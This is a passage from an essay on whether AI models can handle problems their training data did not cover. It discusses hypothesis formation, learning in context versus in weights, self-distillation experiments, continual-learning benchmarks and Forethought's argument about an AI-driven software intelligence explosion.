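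I find this convincing as a defence of the proofs, but the distinction still affects how much developers need to cover. If models can combine techniques, developers need to cover a thousand techniques rather than 10³⁰ sequences. That would make the coverage thesis much more plausible in any field with a stable set of techniques, but it would still be weak for problems that need a new technique.

Researchers could test this by removing every trace of one technique from a model's training data and then giving the model problems that are very hard without it. If the model reinvented the technique, the training data would not have needed to cover it. They could also examine the new proofs for techniques that no mathematician had used. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof, but checking 17 million lines of code for a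 new idea will take time.

### Can models form new hypotheses?

A proof starts from a statement that someone has already chosen, but a scientist often has to come up with the statement. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't come up with a theory as original as general relativity. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. An accountant uses deduction to apply a known rule to a contract, and induction to work out the rule from hundreds of contracts. Abduction is guessing what would explain a surprising fact, as when revenue suddenly falls and the accountant guesses that a delivery was late.

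Zahavy's argument has four steps:

1. Induction corrects errors, and Newton's law made almost none. The main exception was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet.
2. Deduction draws conclusions from assumptions, but it can't supply new assumptions.
3. Einstein must therefore have found his assumptions by abduction, which he did by imagining physical situations such as a fall from a roof.
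4. Language models have no physical experience to imagine with, so they can't make this jump.

The equivalence principle shows what he means. In Newton's physics, an object's inertial mass *m*ᵢ resists acceleration, while its gravitational mass *m*g determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Its acceleration *a* in a gravitational field of strength *g* is

*a* = (*m*g/*m*ᵢ)*g*

Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass were equal to about one part in a billion, so everything falls at the same rate. In Newton's physics, this was a coincidence. Einstein imagined someone in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects the person drops all seem to fall at the same rate, because the floor is accelerating toward them. He concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same phenomenon, which explained why the two masses are equal.

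The first step of Zahavy's argument confuses how a model learns with what it can do afterwards. Training needs errors to correct, but a trained model can look for contradictions in what it has learned without new errors. Zahavy accepts part of this. He thinks a model might notice that the constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and that it could derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model could think of the equivalence principle itself. One clue to that principle, the unexplained equality of inertial and gravitational mass, was something anyone could have read about.

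The last step is also doubtful, because even if Einstein needed to imagine how falling feels, someone else could calculate what happens in the box and notice that it looks like gravity. A model can do such calculations by writing a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra did for a maze. Even Zahavy doesn't regard the obstacle as permanent, since he proposes giving AI interactive world models for this purpose.

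Models have also proposed new formulas. Physicists had long assumed that a certain quantity in collisions of gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, was always zero. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup of AI in science, uses as its main example a formula from GPT-5.2 for cases in which the quantity is nonzero. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in 12 hours, and the physicists on the project spent a week checking the work by hand. One of them, Andrew Strominger, told the Harvard Gazette in *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) that without AI they might have solved the problem the next day or never.

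This result refutes the claim that models only deduce, since somebody had to guess the formula before anyone could prove it. It doesn't refute Zahavy's narrower claim that models can't invent a cause for which no description exists yet, because Strominger had chosen a problem he could state clearly and the answer used only concepts that physicists already had. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy does accept that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease.

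Most hypotheses that professionals form are like the doctor's. If Zahavy is right, AI could still form the hypotheses an auditor or engineer needs, and would fall short mainly of the few scientists who change their field's concepts. Kohli (2026), also of Google DeepMind, expects more and describes a move towards AI agents that generate novel hypotheses themselves.

Choosing which question to study may be a more common difficulty. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in 2025 that science needs a B student who questions what everyone else has missed more than an A+ student who can answer everything. The physicist Suvrat Raju says in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* that current models lack the scientific taste to pick a question worth studying. The same article reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems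 that experts had written for it.

### When the check takes years

Lean's users certified 17 million lines of proof in one day, but physicists had to wait four years, until the eclipse of 1919, to test general relativity's prediction that the sun bends starlight. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that a theory can be mathematically flawless and still not describe our universe. The physicist who wrote it has also taught models to reason about physics, working through companies such as Mercor, so some of their ability in physics comes from coverage that developers paid for.

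Physicists reacted very differently to a theory that no experiment can test yet. In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed with about 400 million tokens of work by GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt".

The clarity of the question also matters. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked as wrong and found physics errors in only 12. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he says in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that interesting physics begins with something confusing.

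His colleague Logan Wright is trying to provide quick feedback from a physical experiment. In his laboratory, Claude controls the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom and collects the measurements, and it can produce as much data in one night as a person would in a week. Like a programming task, the experiment can start again from the same conditions thousands of times. An investment bank can't rerun five years to find out how much of the error in a forecast came from the analyst's reasoning and how much from an unexpected recession.

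## Meeting problems that no training covered

Suppose a company starts selling carbon dioxide removal twenty years in advance, and a bank has to value the company by Friday. No developer can add such companies to the training data in time. Under premise 4 of the argument for coverage, a model can still value the company by splitting the task into parts that its training covered, or by learning what is missing while it works. Developers could instead ignore problems this rare, but the mortgage company couldn't, because most of its loans contained at least one rare problem. Forethought's more radical plan is to cover only AI research and let the resulting AI invent a learning method for all other work.

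### Splitting a problem into familiar parts

Splitting a problem is easiest when its parts are obvious and independent, as in a request for the product of two numbers and the capital of Bolivia. In mathematics, a model can also try many ways to split a problem because the proof checker Lean rejects invalid steps, but professional work often has no such check.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine, its installation and three years of maintenance for a single price of $1.2 million. Sold separately, they would cost $900,000, $60,000 and $240,000. If accountants treat them as three sales, the manufacturer counts the machine and installation as revenue straight away and spreads the maintenance over three years, which gives $1.04 million in the first year. But if the machine is useless without constant adjustments that only this manufacturer can make, accountants may have to treat the contract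 as a single service and spread the whole price evenly over the three years, which gives $400,000 in the first year.

A model may have trained on thousands of examples of both treatments and still divide this contract wrongly. The spreadsheet adds up either way, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake. To divide the contract correctly, the model has to learn the general rule that explains why accountants separate some promises and combine others. A developer could instead collect a few hundred contracts that accountants have already divided and train the model on division as a separate kind of problem. That would work only as long as new contracts resembled the old ones, so the model would still depend on coverage to split the problem correctly.

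### Eight statements about chess

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared how people and language models organise new material. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess and taught it through eight true-or-false statements, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein". Each statement compared two neighbours in the ranking, and each pair's names always came in the same order. The test added statements that reversed the names or compared people further apart.

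Of the 72 participants, 54 learned the statements well enough for the researchers to analyse their tests. People needed about ten repetitions to exceed 90% accuracy. Three models with around 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the statements, needed 35 repetitions. These models then got every learned statement right, but did no better than chance when the names came in the opposite order. Over the whole test, the models averaged 79% when Einstein ranked above Presley and 73% when Presley ranked above Einstein, compared with 90% and 86% for people.

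The same models learned much faster when the statements were in the prompt. They exceeded 90% within two repetitions and did better on the test than after fine-tuning, though still not as well as people.

Many of the people had combined the statements into a single ranking without being told to, and they scored about ten points higher than the rest. When the researchers put the finished ranking in the prompt, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, got almost everything right. It could use the ranking but hadn't derived it from the statements, much as a model might have learned both accounting treatments but not how to divide the contract.

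The comparison slightly overstates how well people did, because it leaves out the quarter of them who learned poorly. The models are also more than two years old. A current model that reasons at length would probably write out the ranking before answering, but it would still lose the ranking at the end of the session.

### Why weights learn slowly

In-context learning works through attention. For every token in a session, the model stores a key **k** and a value **v**, which are lists of numbers. To choose the next token, it computes a query **q**, compares it with all the stored keys, and adds up the values in the proportions

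*aᵢ* = exp(**q** · **k***ᵢ*) / Σ exp(**q** · **k***ⱼ*)

A single remark that a client's financial year ends in March can therefore influence every later answer in the session. Training instead replaces each weight *w* with

*w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss on an example and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The change outlasts the session, but one step rarely teaches the model much, and a larger step would disturb what the same weights do for other questions.

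People seem to need far fewer examples than AI does. A writer for Transformer passed her driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo has had over 130,000 times as much practice. The LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to such comparisons because a learner driver also brings years of life experience. This is a fair point, but a language model also starts a new job having read more than any person could.

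On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel puts the sample efficiency of models in training at about a millionth of a person's. Larger models need fewer examples, but size alone can't close a gap like that. In a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, a model's loss is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data in the best way, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. The developer could then reduce the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is only about 8.5.

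This law describes one way of training, and another method might need much less data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI companies must look for new methods because scale alone will no longer be enough. He told an interviewer that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn to imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

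### Six months of work in one session

According to Patel, the developers reply that the inefficiency of training hardly matters, because a model is trained once and then used in billions of sessions. How well it learns within a session matters more, and this keeps improving. New employees often need six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it wouldn't need to change its weights.

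Memory is one obstacle. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in a session. If an employee's work came to 20,000 tokens an hour, six months of work would produce about 20 million tokens, which would take up 6.4 terabytes, or 46 times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs store less, and assistants often summarise old material to save space, but summaries lose information. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), a model retained 36.8% of what it had learned after three rounds of summarising, compared with 80.4% when the researchers trained the knowledge into its weights.

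Models also fail to use material that fits easily into the prompt. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system, and supplies this knowledge in the prompt. The best model in February 2026, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them, though current models may do considerably better. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its accompanying material, so missing information can't explain most of the failures. It also tested twelve methods of helping models with such tasks, and they did little better than putting everything in the prompt.

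*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on work that is more like six months on the job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five linked assignments. In one series, an agent lists the faults in an old chip design, then needs that list to repair the chip and warn customers. The agents can keep notes, but their weights don't change, and they have to pass each assignment to reach the next. With a second attempt allowed after each failure, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and 23% of the full series.

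An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent has to meet all of them to pass. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only 44% of the time. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. If its disagreements with them were independent, it would disagree on at least one criterion in 58% of assignments, so some good work probably failed.

It is also unclear how much the agents learned from earlier assignments. Claude Opus 5 passed between 66% and 85% of the later assignments it reached, even though these had more criteria. It may have learned from the earlier ones, or the series in which it got that far may have been easier. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agent with its memory wiped before each series, which they have not done.

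However, the software around a model affects its results. The same six models completed an average of 28% of assignments with one agent program and 17% with another. Stored feedback can help too. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a memory, 10.3% when they stored their own experience, and 17% when they stored instructions.

Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone through a series of beginners, each of whom plays once and leaves written advice for the next. Notes seem adequate for some of what an employee learns, such as which colleague can approve an exception, but less so for learning to judge which explanation a nervous client will accept.

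### Moving a session into the weights

Patel proposes putting what a model learns during a session back into its weights. He estimates that between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and models currently learn almost nothing from this work. Some products do learn from use, but they learn the same thing for everyone. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions they accept, and no single office produces that much data.

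One method that might work with less is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself:

1. The model works through a long session and picks up facts, corrections and useful habits.
2. The developer then gives it a task without the record of that session. In this role, the model is the student.
3. A copy with the record in its prompt, the teacher, goes through the student's attempt and assigns its own probabilities to every next token.
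4. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The developer deletes the record, and the model starts its next session with the new weights.

If the student gives a token the probability *p* and the teacher gives it *q*, the difference between them at each position is

*D* = Σ *p* log₂ (*p*/*q*)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the model learned in the session that a client counts revenue on acceptance of the goods and not on shipment. Without the record, the student gives "acceptance" a probability of 20% and "shipment" 80%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. Then *D* is about 2 bits. Where the session makes no difference to the next word, *D* is zero. Training therefore concentrates on what the session taught, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the transcript would also train the model to reproduce every greeting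 and false start.

The method doesn't need a grader, so it could work for tasks where RLVR can't be used. But the student can learn only what the teacher has extracted from the session. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a version for mathematics in which the teacher receives the correct answer, which no one can supply for most new problems at work.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher expert demonstrations or new articles instead of the record of a session. A model trained this way on articles about natural disasters in 2025 answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed foreign aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. So the narrow learning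 in the chess experiment may be partly due to ordinary fine-tuning. Another model learned chemistry, the use of software tools and medical reasoning one after another without getting worse at the earlier skills.

The method depends on how well the model learns in context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat fine-tuning by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. This is encouraging for much larger models, although the method took about 2.5 times as much computation.

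The experiments in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) are closer to Patel's proposal. Agents attempted each of 749 programming tasks and six text-adventure games several times, with the record of earlier attempts in the prompt. The researchers then trained this experience into the weights and tested the agents on the same tasks without the record.

| Condition | Programming tasks solved | Average game score |
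|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Record of earlier attempts in the prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Distillation from a teacher with the record | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning reached only 17.7% on the programming tasks and needed 9.6 times as many attempts. But the successful version of distillation trained the student on decisions the teacher had written. When the student wrote its own attempts, as Patel suggests, it recovered only 9.1% of the gain from experience in one game and 0.4% in another. Gou and colleagues suspect that the student rarely reached the situations in which the teacher could help. For example, a student that never opens a drawer gets no advice about the key inside it.

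The programming result also mostly measures memorization of tasks the model has already attempted. Its success rate rose 46.1 points on those tasks but only 4.2 points, from 4.6% to 8.8%, on 494 new ones. The transfer ratio, which is the gain on new tasks divided by the gain on familiar ones, is therefore 0.09, about the same as for agents that moved from one training environment to another.

Learning several jobs in a row may be harder still. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that its version of the method preserved old skills better than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with that version on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, and found the opposite. Self-distillation raised the mathematics score from 33% to 56%, but it fell back to 34% by the end of the sequence. The tool-use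 score fell to 10%, below its original 49%. In another setting, where the teacher's weights gradually followed the student's, the model collapsed almost completely. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores more slowly, but they finished above the original model's in every category.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the detail of the feedback. A teacher that corrects every token also passes on its mistakes and habits of phrasing, and if the teacher then learns from the student, these can build up. The losses were largest on tests that partly resembled the training. A model moved from a bank to an insurer might therefore be more likely to forget than one moved to a kitchen.

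Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is that after a day at work a model would build simulations of that workplace and practise in them overnight. EfficientZero, an AI that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, did something similar by playing many simulated games for each real one. But an office is much harder to simulate, and Gou's team found that simulation made training less effective even in text adventures. Training recovered 57% of the gain from experience on average when a language model simulated the game's responses, and 84% when the researchers left those responses out.

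For now, models that learn on the job seem to improve mainly at problems like the ones they meet there. That could still be enough for the coverage thesis, because customers would supply the examples that developers missed. Patel expects more from learning on the job. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work with someone for a week, get a thumbs up, absorb what it had learned, and then use each new skill to get started on related work.

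### Covering AI research alone

Forethought's plan needs full coverage of only one occupation. Its argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies cover AI research so well that AI alone makes as much progress as their human researchers would alone.
2. AI then improves AI software faster and faster, in what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.
3. One result is a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does.
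4. The method also works for jobs that had no part in its development.
5. Companies collect the modest amount of data that each job requires, and AI learns the job.

AI companies are well placed to satisfy the first premise because they can watch AI research in their own offices, see where a model fails and build training tasks to address those failures. But Forethought concedes that this could take a long time if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly. The companies might have to cover most parts of a very varied job, including the judgement, which Kirgis's agents lacked, about when to abandon an approach.

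The fourth premise rests on a distinction between trained networks and learning algorithms. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved in hunter-gatherers, and people now use it for string theory. Forethought concludes that poor generalisation in today's networks is no reason to expect a new learning algorithm to generalise poorly.

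The distinction is sound, but of the three examples, only human learning is both general and efficient. AlphaZero and transformers are general, but AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator and tens of millions of practice games for each game it learned, and transformers need enormous amounts of data in each new field. Even people learn quickly partly because so much of what they already know applies to the new job.

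Forethought reasonably answers that developers could test for both properties. They could use mathematics and programming to find an efficient learning method, then see how quickly it learns an online role-playing game, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. Developers could keep only the methods that did well on such work, whereas evolution never selected human learning for it.

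Even an excellent learner can't extract information that the data doesn't contain. If it saw only verdicts, it would need as many court cases as anyone else to detect that a lawyer's new strategy works slightly better. To need fewer, it would have to learn more from each case, perhaps by using the jurors' questions or knowledge of how people make decisions.

Forethought expects data on ordinary work to be fairly easy to collect. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors, but they could have an AI trained on it for their own use only. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

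### Techniques that nobody has written about

Forethought itself objects that AI would lack human-written explanations of the techniques it invented, so it might fall below human level again just as it began to change the field. AI could write its own explanations and examples, but producing enough of them would take time and computing power, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax.

Forethought expects the tax to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because every new technique arrives with the same handicap. Suppose the first major advance takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. An unlimited series of advances would then take

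12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If the tax makes every advance take 50% longer, the total rises to 60 months, but each advance still takes less time than the last. If the tax instead compounded, multiplying the time by a further 1.5 with each advance, each would take 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, and progress would slow down.

The burden of missing literature could grow if each technique built on earlier ones that people had never written about either. It would disappear once AI could master a technique from a few papers, which is the ability the plan is meant to produce. So the main question is whether AI can develop such a learner before the burden becomes too great. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion.

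If the plan works, AI could match experts in most occupations even though developers had covered only one. But the AI that matched them would no longer depend on coverage. Three examples of carbon-removal companies would be too few to interpolate between, so to value a fourth, the AI would need to know something general about contracts, costs and risk. The coverage thesis would then be true only of how developers built the final system, because the system itself would learn much as people do, by inferring general rules.
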